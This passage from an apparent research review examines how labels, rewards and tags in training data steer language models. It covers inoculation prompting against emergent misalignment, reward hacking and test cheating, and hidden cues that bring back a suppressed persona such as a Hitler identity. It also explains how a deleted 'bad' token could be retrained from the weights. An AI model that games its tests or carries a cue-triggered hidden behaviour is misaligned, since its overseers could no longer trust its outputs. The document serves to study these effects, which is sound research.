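The most direct evidence comes from negative-aware training, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning From Failure*. They had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 school mathematics problems three times each, writing out its reasoning and calling a calculator. About 9,000 attempts reached the right answer and 12,000 did not. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 chat models on these attempts, adding a sentence after each problem that requested a solution that "correctly" or "incorrectly" answers the question, depending on whether the attempt had succeeded. At test time, they always used the "correctly" version.

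The table compares training on successes only, on successes plus 10,000 failures without labels, and on the same mixture with labels. Scores are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Successes | Successes only | With unlabelled failures | With labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2,000 | 55.90 | 63.39 | 64.64 |
| 7B | 5,000 | 64.17 | 64.95 | 67.42 |
| 13B | 2,000 | 65.18 | 66.53 | 67.74 |
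| 13B | 5,000 | 70.76 | 69.10 | 71.28 |

In the top row, 7.5 of the 8.7 points gained required no label. The model got better at mathematics by imitating wrong solutions that were not marked as wrong. Failed attempts evidently contain a lot of useful information about the task, such as new problems, the format of a calculator call and many correct steps before the mistake. Adding them also lengthens training, because two passes over 12,000 examples involve six times as many updates as two passes over 2,000. For the smaller model, adding 10,000 unlabelled failures helped nearly as much as adding 3,000 successes.

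The unlabelled model solved 44% of the GSM8K test problems, even though five-sixths of the attempts in that mixture were wrong. A model that reproduced the mixture exactly would solve only about one in six. A likely reason for the difference is that attempts go wrong in different places and in different ways, so the most common next step is usually still sound.

The failures were less useful when there were more successes. For the 13B model with 5,000 successes, adding unlabelled failures lowered the score by 1.7 points. Labels helped in all four settings, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, and more with 5,000 successes than with 2,000. That makes sense if labels work by keeping failures separate from successes, since a model with plenty of good examples has less to gain from imitating bad ones.

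Results on other tasks are similar. When the models reasoned in plain text without a calculator, the three scores were 52.7, 58.5 and 59.4. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the 7B model scored 55.4, 62.4 and 65.8, so the label accounted for about a third of the gain. In the later version of the paper, *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), labelled failures improved five models by 2.0 to 17.2 points over training on successes. Those comparisons leave out the unlabelled mixture, so they do not separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra data.

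### How well the labels keep failures apart

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses its labels here, because a model learns both useful and harmful things from failed attempts. Calculator errors are a better measure. Incorrect calls made up 4.0% of calculator calls in the successful attempts and 15.3% in the full mixture. On the GSM8K test, the 7B model trained on successes made errors in 3.6% of its calls, the unlabelled model in 10.5% and the labelled model in 7.9%. A model that perfectly separated successful from failed attempts would have matched the 3.6%. The labels removed a little over a third of the extra errors, so the model did condition on them, but only partly.

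A test with worse failures supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failed attempts with 10,000 from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model, again labelling them as failures. Average accuracy was 52.7 with 2,000 successes and 58.0 with 5,000, 3.2 and 6.2 points below training on successes alone. The model uses the same weights under both labels, so learning from failures can either improve or harm its answers under the favourable label.

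In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that training on unlabelled failures can even work better than training on successes. They trained one copy of a model only on mathematics reasoning that reached the right answer and another only on reasoning that did not. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two copies scored about the same in mathematics (53.5), but on general reasoning the copy trained on failures scored 66.2 and the other 51.4. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the failures and the valid steps they contain. Another, simpler reason may be that the fault in many of the failures lay in the checking of the answer and not in the reasoning. When the researchers had another model classify 3,660 mathematics failures, it put 2,599 in a category named "evaluation system", which supports this explanation if the name means what it suggests.

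Models also seem to learn more from plausible mistakes than from obvious ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then chose the answer that was likely under the first copy and unlikely under the second. Near-miss answers worked best for training the second copy, although answers taken from an unrelated test also helped. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, found that plausible failures also worked better in preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Both methods use valence to steer away from wrong answers, so the results support the point about the quality of mistakes but don't show what a label in the input does.

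### Two grades of failure

Labels can also distinguish between failures. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, Wang and colleagues measured how much each failed answer overlapped with the right one. They gave one label to failures with an overlap below 0.4 and another to the rest. The table shows exact-match accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training | 7B | 13B |
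|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Failures without labels | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| One label for failures | 28.8 | 28.4 |
| Two labels for failures | 29.8 | 29.6 |

The second grade raised each model's score by about one point. With one label, performance started to drop when the number of failures rose from 500 to 1,000, but with two labels it kept improving.

Splitting the failures does not change which answers count as successes, so it does not change the ideal policy under the favourable label. The benefit must come from how a real network learns. Giving nearly right and hopeless answers the same label may blur the boundary between good and bad, and a separate label may let the model learn more from the nearly right ones. The grades had descriptive wording, such as "mostly correct", but the gain could come from the finer grouping alone. Training the same two-grade model with meaningless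 labels would show whether the wording also matters.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

Wang and colleagues tested the wording of their ordinary two-label scheme, including a version with the two labels reversed throughout training. Judging by the scores, they appear to have used the 7B model with 2,000 successes.

| Kind of label | On successes | On failures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
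| Meaningless strings | One random string | Another random string | 64.04 |
| Ordinary words | "Good" | "Bad" | 63.91 |
| Ordinary words | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | 63.55 |
| Reversed words | "Incorrect" | "Correct" | 63.33 |
| Single letters | "A" | "B" | 63.15 |

Meaningless strings worked as well as words, and reversing the words lowered performance by 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of their method comes simply from telling the two groups apart.

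The scores support only part of that conclusion. They average 63.6, while the model trained on the same failures without labels scored 63.4. The model trained with the labels "A" and "B" scored lower than the one without labels. With benchmarks of these sizes, the choice of test questions alone gives each model's average a standard error of about 0.7 points, although comparisons on the same questions are somewhat more precise. Differences between training runs add further error. In the main experiment, a slightly longer version of the "correct" and "incorrect" labels scored 64.6, a point above the shorter version in this table. The test therefore cannot show whether one wording is slightly better than another, or whether these particular labels helped at all.

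The result with reversed labels does rule out a large effect of the words' earlier meaning. At test time, every model received the label it had been trained to associate with successes, so the model with reversed labels was prompted for a solution that "incorrectly" answers the question. If the word had kept its ordinary meaning, accuracy should have fallen sharply.

Three accounts of the label make different predictions for that model:

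| Account | Accuracy when asked for "incorrect" | Accuracy when asked for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| The label only marks a group | High | Low |
| The word keeps its earlier meaning | Low | High |
| The model ignores the label | About 63 | About 63 |
| Measured | 63.33 | Not tested |

The measured value fits both the grouping and indifference accounts. Asking the reversed model for "correct" would distinguish them, because the grouping account predicts that this request would produce more wrong solutions. The calculator errors make complete indifference unlikely, at least for the model with ordinary labels.

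*Chain of Hindsight* compared phrases with a plain binary label, and raters slightly preferred the phrases, so natural wording may have a small benefit. But the binary label was not a nonsense label, since it was still recognisably positive or negative.

### Flipped labels in the prompt

Many more experiments change the labels in a prompt without changing the model's weights. They use in-context learning, where a language model reads labeled examples and then labels a new case. The label here is the model's output rather than a judgement of that output, but researchers can still reverse the labels in the examples or replace them with nonsense.

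Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples of each class in tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They flipped the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score well below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Smaller models barely changed their answers.

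When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, large models lost little accuracy. Small models lost much more, evidently because they had relied on what the usual words mean. Training models to follow instructions strengthened both their use of word meanings and their ability to learn labels from examples. With nonsense labels, the instruction-trained version of Google's PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than the original. But instruction-trained PaLM models of every size did no better than guessing at following flipped labels.

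Newer results for small models are consistent with this. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and the models never gave the right answer under the flipped meanings. When they moved towards the labels in the prompt, they became less accurate and did not learn a coherent reversed rule.

Models can still learn from the labels in their examples. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that random labels almost always made models' predictions worse where they could do the task at all. Min and colleagues had argued in 2022 that random labels hardly hurt performance, and the 2023 study repeated their test with more examples and measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. Models also learned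 to identify which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task that could not have been in their training data. With flipped labels, however, performance levelled off before the new labels fully overrode the models' earlier preferences, and extra instructions in the prompt did not solve this.

Krishna Kumar found no reversal in a range of model sizes that includes Llama-2-7B, but the 7B model of Wang and colleagues did well when "incorrect" marked its successes. The results most plausibly differ because of the amount and kind of learning. A prompt with a few dozen examples has to work against associations stored in the weights, whereas fine-tuning on 12,000 examples can change those associations. Results from prompts are therefore a poor guide to how much wording matters after training.

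### Flipped rewards in the prompt

Other experiments put the model's own attempts in the prompt with a reward for each, which is closer to an evaluation of output. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, let models retry programming problems and tasks in a text-based science game. The models improved over repeated attempts, and they improved almost as much when the rewards were flipped, random or absent.

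To hold the attempts constant, Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five earlier programs under each reward condition. Of 360 problem-model pairs, 213 showed no improvement over working without earlier attempts, and 133 improved but did no better with true rewards than with false ones. Only 14 improved most with true rewards. This count probably understates small effects, because the method treats a tie as a sign that rewards don't matter, and ties must have been common. Without ties, true rewards would have done best in about a third of the 147 improved pairs by chance, even if rewards made no difference.

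Showing a model its lowest-scoring earlier program raised that program's average log-probability per token by 0.416. Kwon and colleagues estimated the effect of reward at about 14% of this increase by comparing a false high reward with no reward. Replacing the true low reward with the false high one is closer to a token swap, and its effect was about twice as large (0.114, or 27%). The model did respond to valence, but much less than to the attempt itself. Shuffling the lines of earlier programs hardly changed the average score (0.243 against 0.245), while using programs written for other problems cut it to 0.122. As in negative-aware training, most of the benefit came from relevant task content.

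Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. Their models sorted user requests into as many as 150 categories and were told in a sentence after each attempt whether the choice was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of banking questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2% when the prompt included these rewards and kept only successful attempts. Removing or inverting the rewards eliminated almost all of the gain. The models could also learn when the category names were meaningless strings, but only with rewards. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), setting all rewards in the prompt to zero likewise lowered performance.

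Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues gave a model earlier attempts at the same problem it had to solve, and a capable model can reuse the correct parts of a program without seeing a score. In the sorting task, the earlier attempts concern other requests, and a wrong category looks much like a right one. When the category names are meaningless, the reward is the only evidence of which category is right. An evaluation in the prompt should matter most when the model can't easily judge an attempt's quality from the attempt alone.

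The sorting experiments also suggest that models can use praise more easily than criticism. When Monea and colleagues kept failed attempts in the prompt with accurate negative feedback, their simplest method no longer learned effectively. The difference may reflect both how models handle positive and negative feedback and how much information each label gives, since "right" identifies the answer while "wrong" rules out only one of 150 categories.

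### Tags that change what a model absorbs

In all these experiments, the label or reward is in the input when the model answers. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found that a tag can also affect what a model learns from a text, even if the tag is absent when the model later uses that knowledge.

Researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about them. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". The training data also contained definitions that linked aliases to names, each beginning with one of two tags made of random characters. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did, so the model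 could learn from the data which tag was reliable.

In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, each carrying one of the two tags. All the definitions were true, and the training data included no questions about these aliases. When they later asked such questions without a tag, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The training loss on the definitions was practically the same under both tags, but the model used the content of the reliably tagged definitions more when answering questions.

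The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it disappeared when the first-stage tags were right only half the time. When each tag was 95% reliable, the tag influenced the model more than whether the definition agreed with the questions. However, on direct questions about who an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable one. This did not happen when the researchers combined the two stages. The difference between reliable and unreliable tags is therefore better established than the idea that a reliable tag increases learning above its normal level.

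The tag may work by changing which other outputs an update affects. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the weight changes that a definition and its related questions would each produce. The changes pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so training on the definition also moved the model towards the right answers. The effect weakened when each update averaged over more examples, which fits this explanation, but overall performance fell too.

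This result concerns definitions learned in the weights. When the experimenters put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model used them to answer, but it did no later learning that a tag could influence.

Ordinary words can have a similar effect without the first stage. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model only on new definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings. The model learned the "is" statements better when asked directly who an alias stood for, but not when asked about facts such as the country where the person had lived. The meaning a word already has can therefore influence learning, and a random string can acquire a comparable influence from its training data.

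A label such as "incorrect" in negative-aware training might also work this way, by reducing how much of a failed solution carries over to other problems. The label would then affect what the model learns as well as select its behaviour at test time. Low-quality failures still cause harm, however, so any such protection is limited.

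## What remains when the token is removed

In a token swap, the input still contains a label from training. Removing the token tests how labelled training changed the model's default, meaning its behaviour when the input contains no label. A model may write much worse answers after "bad" than after "good" whether training made its default better or worse. The default also matters more in practice, because most people type a question without adding a label.

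The training objective determines the model's behavior without an evaluative token only if some training examples had no label or had a null token. A null token also provides a baseline for measuring a label's effect, and even for amplifying it.

### Amplifying a label with a null token

The difference between a model's predictions with "good" and with the null token shows the effect of the label. Guidance, a technique that began in image generation, multiplies this difference by a weight $w$:

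$$\log \pi_w(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid \varnothing, x) + w\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid \text{good}, x) - \log \pi(y \mid \varnothing, x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

A weight of 0 gives the default, a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger weight pushes the model further in the direction of the label. For a perfectly trained model, Bayes' rule turns the bracket into the log-probability that the evaluator approves, plus a constant. The result is

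$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^w.$$

In the earlier example with three answers, accuracy is 50% at a guidance weight of 0, 88% at 1, 98% at 2 and 99.8% at 3. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the same series of policies as the penalty shrinks, but the developer has to choose the penalty before training. With guidance, one trained model can produce every policy in the series.

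*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applied this to simulated robots. The network produces an action by refining random noise in small steps. In training, an action gets the label 1 if a separate value network rates it at least as good as the policy's average in that state, and 0 otherwise. A null token replaces the label 10% of the time. At each refinement step, the robot's program adds $w$ times the prediction under label 1 to $(1-w)$ times the prediction under the null token.

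Frans and colleagues prove that multiplying a policy by any non-negative function that rises with an action's advantage cannot lower the expected return, assuming exact advantages and exact sampling. In experiments, they compared guidance with advantage-weighted regression, using the same value network and the same kind of policy for both. Guidance scored higher on 14 of 17 tasks, tied on one and scored lower on two, although results often varied widely between training runs. On these tasks, an evaluation was usually more useful as an input than as a weight on the update.

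Larger weights helped even though, in theory, they should have made no difference. Under this labelling rule, an action's chance of getting the label 1 is either 0 or 1, and raising those numbers to a power doesn't change them. The larger weights probably helped because the trained network only partly separates the two groups of actions, and the extra weight makes up for some of the shortfall.

Guidance also works for labels that are neither good nor bad, such as goals. Frans and colleagues trained agents to reach requested goals. Averaged over 24 tasks, the success rate was 2.6% for imitation without a goal, 16.6% with the goal as an ordinary input and 22.2% with a guidance weight of 3. The low rate without a goal is expected, because the agent has no way of knowing where to go. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) extends guidance to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning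 algorithm, by adding an unconditional branch to the policy.

### Training on a trait while asking for it

Inoculation prompting relies on how a model behaves once a training label is removed. When data teach something useful but also show an unwanted trait, the developer labels the training examples with an instruction that asks for the trait, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out afterwards.

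Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published inoculation prompting in the same month, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. The instruction resembles a "bad" token worded as a request, because it comes before the answer and names what is wrong with it. Unlike conditional training, inoculation doesn't need good answers with their own label, and it can work when every answer shows the unwanted trait.

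In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, this training gave the model both habits, even on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed, but still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was to capitalise instead, the model still often used Spanish but almost never wrote in capitals without the instruction.

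A second dataset was half Spanish and half French, with no capitals. A model trained on it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half had an instruction, the model reliably answered in French. The training objective predicts this result, because only the French answers came without an instruction. The capitals experiment is better evidence about defaults because the objective does not predict its result. Every example in it had the instruction, so a model that kept answering in Spanish by default would have had the same loss.

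Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow trait, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in their own scoring, and odd tastes in art and music. In each case, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced these harmful answers when the instruction was absent. The models still showed the narrow trait by default. For example, the one trained on insecure code still wrote it.

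Wichers and colleagues tested four other traits, each with several wordings of the instruction.

| Trait in the training data | What the instruction asks for or states | Default after training, compared with training without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Code that fails on other inputs | Less cheating, more correct solutions |
| Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Such reviews have higher ratings | Much better accuracy where the pattern is reversed |
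| Always agreeing with the user's mathematics | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, slightly weaker mathematics |
| Persuasive but abusive replies | A mean and disrespectful reply | Less abuse, slightly more persuasive |

Every training solution in the coding test was a cheat, but with two of the four instructions the model solved more problems properly than before training. It could still learn from the cheats how to write Python syntax and follow a request, much as models learned from unlabelled failures in other experiments. Wichers and colleagues also tried training the model without any instruction and then warning it against the trait at test time, which worked less well in all four settings.

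### Irrelevant and nonsense instructions

Controls in both papers are evidence against the explanation that any added text would have this effect. Under that explanation, the model would tie the trait to the text regardless of its content, and the trait would disappear when the text was removed.

For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared four additions. The instruction about malice worked, and so did a specific one describing code with subtle errors. A nonsense string did not work, and neither did a placebo worded almost like the specific instruction but with no mention of errors. Wichers and colleagues got much worse results from unrelated coding instructions, such as one to avoid C#. In the restaurant test, naming food or shoe size instead of ambiance also worked much less well.

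These results can be reconciled with those from negative-aware training, where random strings worked about as well as "correct" and "incorrect". There, the strings separated successes from failures, and the model received the success string at test time. In the insecure-code test, every example had the same string, so it could not distinguish between examples, and it was absent at test time. A meaningless label can evidently select a behaviour without preventing training from changing what the model does when the label is absent.

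Words can acquire the meaning they need through training. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with one of these sentences in front. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. Neither sentence mentions language or capitals, so the suppression must have come from what the model had learned to write after them.

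The protection can be narrow. In the mathematics test by Wichers and colleagues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions. It helps to describe the trait itself, not just something that accompanies it.

### Why an explained trait spreads less

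Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training changes a model most when the model had given the correct continuation a low probability. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training on Spanish answers changes the model less, so there is less change to spread to inputs without the instruction.

Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Let $D$ be how strongly the model shows the trait by default before training, $E$ how strongly it shows the trait under the instruction before training, and $T$ the level that training teaches. If a share $k$ of the change under the instruction carries over to the default, then

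$$\text{new default} = D + k\,(T - E).$$

Suppose the trait appears in 5% of answers by default and in 90% of the training answers, and that $k$ is 0.8. An irrelevant instruction leaves $E$ at 5%, so the default rises to 73%. An instruction that raises $E$ to 80% leaves a gap of only 10 points between $E$ and the training answers, so the default rises to 13%. If the instruction raises $E$ above 90%, training lowers the default below its original 5%.

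In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues measured changes in eight traits under four combinations of data and instruction, and $k$ was consistently close to 1. In one case, training pushed a default below its starting point. The formula also accounts for an unwanted side effect. They wanted one model to learn empathy but not playfulness, but the instruction to be playful blocked both. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already raised empathy before training began.

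If this account is right, instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training should also protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four cases. In a fifth case, the coding test with a base model, none of the instructions brought out any cheating before training, so the formula predicts no protection, but they still protected the model's default behavior. Perhaps the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, learned to do so early enough in training for the instruction to take effect.

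Tan and colleagues also consider it possible that the model learns the trait in full, but only as a response to the instruction. Both explanations predict that the trained model won't show the trait without the instruction, but they predict different behavior when the instruction returns. If the trait was simply unsurprising during training, the trained model should behave much as the original model does under the same instruction. If the model tied the trait to the instruction, it should show the trait far more than the original does.

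The evidence is mixed. Wichers and colleagues gave six models the instruction again and compared them with models trained on the same data without it. Two of the six showed more of the trait than the comparison models when asked for it. The original model would be a better baseline, because training without the instruction also teaches the trait.

A third possibility is that an added instruction weakens learning in general. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish made capitals less frequent, though this did not happen with a smaller model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) also found that inoculation can hold back desired traits, and cites work by Riché and Warncke in which wanted behaviour came to depend too much on the training context. General weakening cannot be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions protect poorly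 against the unwanted trait. But a developer who measures only that trait could mistake a model that learned little for one that learned selectively.

### When the trait comes back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated models under many system prompts, the general instructions that precede a conversation. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all to questions that asked for a distinctive format. After ordinary training, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format.

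After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models adopted the Hitler persona at most 1% of the time without the prompt. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The prompt never names Hitler, so the models must have learned which character to adopt and tied it to the prompt. This strongly supports the rival account, at least for the part of the behaviour that the prompt did not explain.

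A second prompt, which attributed the answers to a well-known twentieth-century person, gave a cleaner result. No model showed the persona by default, and only prompts very close to the original brought it back. Two prompts can't establish a rule, but the difference between them is consistent with the idea that a model learns less from the answers when the prompt explains them more fully.

A test prompt can apparently bring back a trained behavior because it resembles the training prompt, even if it asks for the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in some models, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the first prompt, some models never showed the persona and others showed it 90% of the time. Similarly, models inoculated with the instruction about malice gave harmful answers when told to be truthful, while the original model and one trained on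 secure code did not.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal states under other prompts with those under the inoculation prompt. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced more similar states. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether the trait returns more strongly when the training answers are more surprising to the model. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to, then asked it about other subjects. With the instruction present, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers. The rate was 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the same instruction, and in that case related or opposite prompts had no effect. In tests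 with two other models, misalignment under such prompts rose with how improbable the training answers had been. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

These results partly reconcile the two accounts. A model needs to learn little to produce the part of an answer that the instruction already makes likely. It still has to learn the rest, and can make that part depend on the instruction. The amount that returns would then depend on how well the instruction explained the data.

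This kind of dependence can form without an explicit instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with no added label. Even when 90% of the data were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt and 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%. The coding context had become an unintended label, so a test without it would have missed almost all of the misalignment.

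### Giving the default its own examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced such leakage with something close to a null token. They assumed a developer can identify a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They gave these examples varied ordinary prompts and kept the inoculation prompt on all the others. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

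In all six combinations of model and traits, the models showed the unwanted trait less often than after standard inoculation when the prompt did not ask for it. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Repetition explains only part of the improvement, because repeating the same examples under the inoculation prompt helped less. Varied prompts usually worked better than a single neutral one, presumably because they covered more of the inputs a user might enter.

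Replacing some of the clean default examples with answers that showed the unwanted trait increased leakage substantially. Putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt had little effect on leakage, but it weakened the trait under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced. A conditional model should behave this way, since it reproduces the mix of answers that followed each prompt in training.

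Clean examples can also strengthen the effect of a hidden cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that training a model only on data that were associated with a trait and always contained a particular cue often had little effect. When they added clean examples of the same kind of task without the cue, the model learned to show the trait when the cue was present. In a harmless version with answers in German, training longer on the original data did not produce the effect, so extra training steps were not the cause.

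The effect also occurred with inoculation. Clarke and colleagues trained a small model on answers that exploited the way they were scored, each preceded by an inoculation prompt. When that prompt was present at test time, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, not far above the 4.3% for the untrained model. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth of the training data were of this kind and the rest were clean answers under an ordinary prompt. With the ordinary prompt at test time, it was 4.5%, close to the untrained model's range. Removing the inoculation prompt therefore made both datasets look almost harmless. The figures under that prompt probably overstate the typical effect, because they come from the point in each training run where misalignment was highest.

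To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model that predicts the trait from two features, the task and the cue. In the original data the two always occur together, so nothing shows which one goes with the trait. A method that favours small changes attributes the trait mostly to the task, which is the larger feature, so the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the cue the better explanation.

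The regression model describes a different route to a conditional trait from the one Tan and colleagues describe. Their instructions protect the default because of what they mean. In the regression model, a cue can work without meaning anything, as long as other examples lack it. This model cannot explain why placebo instructions fail, and Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain why a large enough set of the original data sometimes teaches the trait without any clean examples. Both routes may operate in the same trained model.

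Clarke's and Dymkiewicz's findings are compatible, even though clean data look harmful in one and helpful in the other. Clean examples under ordinary prompts teach the model its default behavior, but they also make the inoculation prompt a better predictor of the trait. A developer who wants to weaken the trait both with and without the inoculation prompt therefore needs clean examples under both conditions.

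### Deleting the bad token

Lu and colleagues propose that a developer using Quark could erase the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before release, since these tokens can elicit bad behaviour. They expect this to make bad outputs less common, but concede that it does not fully solve the problem. They infer the benefit from the strong correlation between the tokens and reward, not from a test of a model without the tokens.

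In an online discussion, a reader of the work by Korbak and colleagues also suggested deleting the embedding, so that anyone who wanted the "bad" mode would have to rediscover it. Another commenter proposed going further and blocking the corresponding direction in the network's internal activity. The discussion includes no test of either idea.

Deleting the token removes one way of triggering the behaviour, but the behaviour depends on weights that the model uses for every input. In the models of Korbak and colleagues, each token's embedding has 768 of the 124 million parameters. Someone with the weights and some examples of bad text could train a new embedding without changing the other weights. That would probably take far less effort than teaching the behaviour from scratch.

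The missing policy may also be recoverable from the labels that remain. In a perfectly trained model with a null token, the default is a weighted average of the policies under "good" and "bad". Rearranging that average gives

$$\pi(y \mid \text{bad}, x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid \varnothing, x) - p(\text{good} \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid \text{good}, x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}.$$

In the three-answer example, the wrong answer's share is 50% by default and 12.2% under "good", and 41% of all answers are labelled "good". From these figures, the formula gives 76.3%, exactly the wrong answer's share under the deleted token. Real networks only approximate this balance, so the reconstruction would be less accurate, but the information remains after the token is deleted.

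Often nobody would need to reconstruct the "bad" token to get the bad behaviour. Korbak and colleagues labelled nearly all sentences "bad", so a model that reproduces their data by default would be almost as toxic with no token as with the "bad" token. For such a model, making sure that "good" is always present matters more than deleting "bad".

Even that is not a complete safeguard, because hostile prompts drew toxic text from these models after the "good" token. Dubiński and colleagues also found that prompts that merely resembled a training cue could bring back the behaviour attached to it. Ordinary words close in meaning to a deleted token might do the same, although a special token with no earlier meaning may have fewer such neighbours than a sentence does.

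Deletion is more useful when the developer keeps the weights private and users can only send text. The developer can then block the token in every request, which has much the same effect as erasing it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement. They trained models to show an unwanted trait mainly when the inoculation prompt came with a password, which a service could strip from unauthorised requests. Incorrect passwords brought out much less of the trait. A fair test of deletion would measure the model's default behaviour and its response to hostile prompts. For a model with public weights, it would also measure how many examples the model needs to learn a working replacement for the token.

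## Methods in which the evaluation also changes the weights

Many practical systems use the same evaluation as both conditioning information and a learning signal. They put a label in the model's input, and they also give good outputs more weight in the loss, or repeatedly ask the model for good outputs and train on the results.

Two measurements help to separate the effect of conditioning from that of a learning signal. The first is the gap in quality between the favourable and the unfavourable token at a single point in training. The second is the shift in quality over training under one fixed token. Conditioning on fixed data produces a gap but no further shift once the model has learned the labels, whereas a pure learning signal produces a shift and no gap.

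In the three-answer example, repeatedly sampling and retraining under "good" shrank the gap in accuracy between "good" and "bad" from 64 percentage points to about 31 and then 7. The gap shrank because nearly all the answers had become correct, not because the token had a weaker effect. In every round, swapping "good" for "bad" divides the odds of the concise answer against the wrong one by 81, because that factor depends only on the evaluator. Odds are therefore a safer measure of the token's effect than percentage points.

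### A label and a weight on the same data

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 70,000 conversations that users of OpenAI's chatbots had shared. About 6,000 came from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. The source served as a rough grade, because nobody graded the conversations individually. A marker at every turn identified the source, and each GPT-3.5 conversation counted a tenth as much in the loss as a GPT-4 conversation. At test time, the prompt contained the GPT-4 marker.

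The researchers then removed the markers, the weights or both. The table shows win rates averaged over three sets of instructions. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of older OpenAI models.

| | Equal weights | Weights of 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No source marker | 52.7% | 60.5% |
| Source marker | 74.0% | 77.3% |

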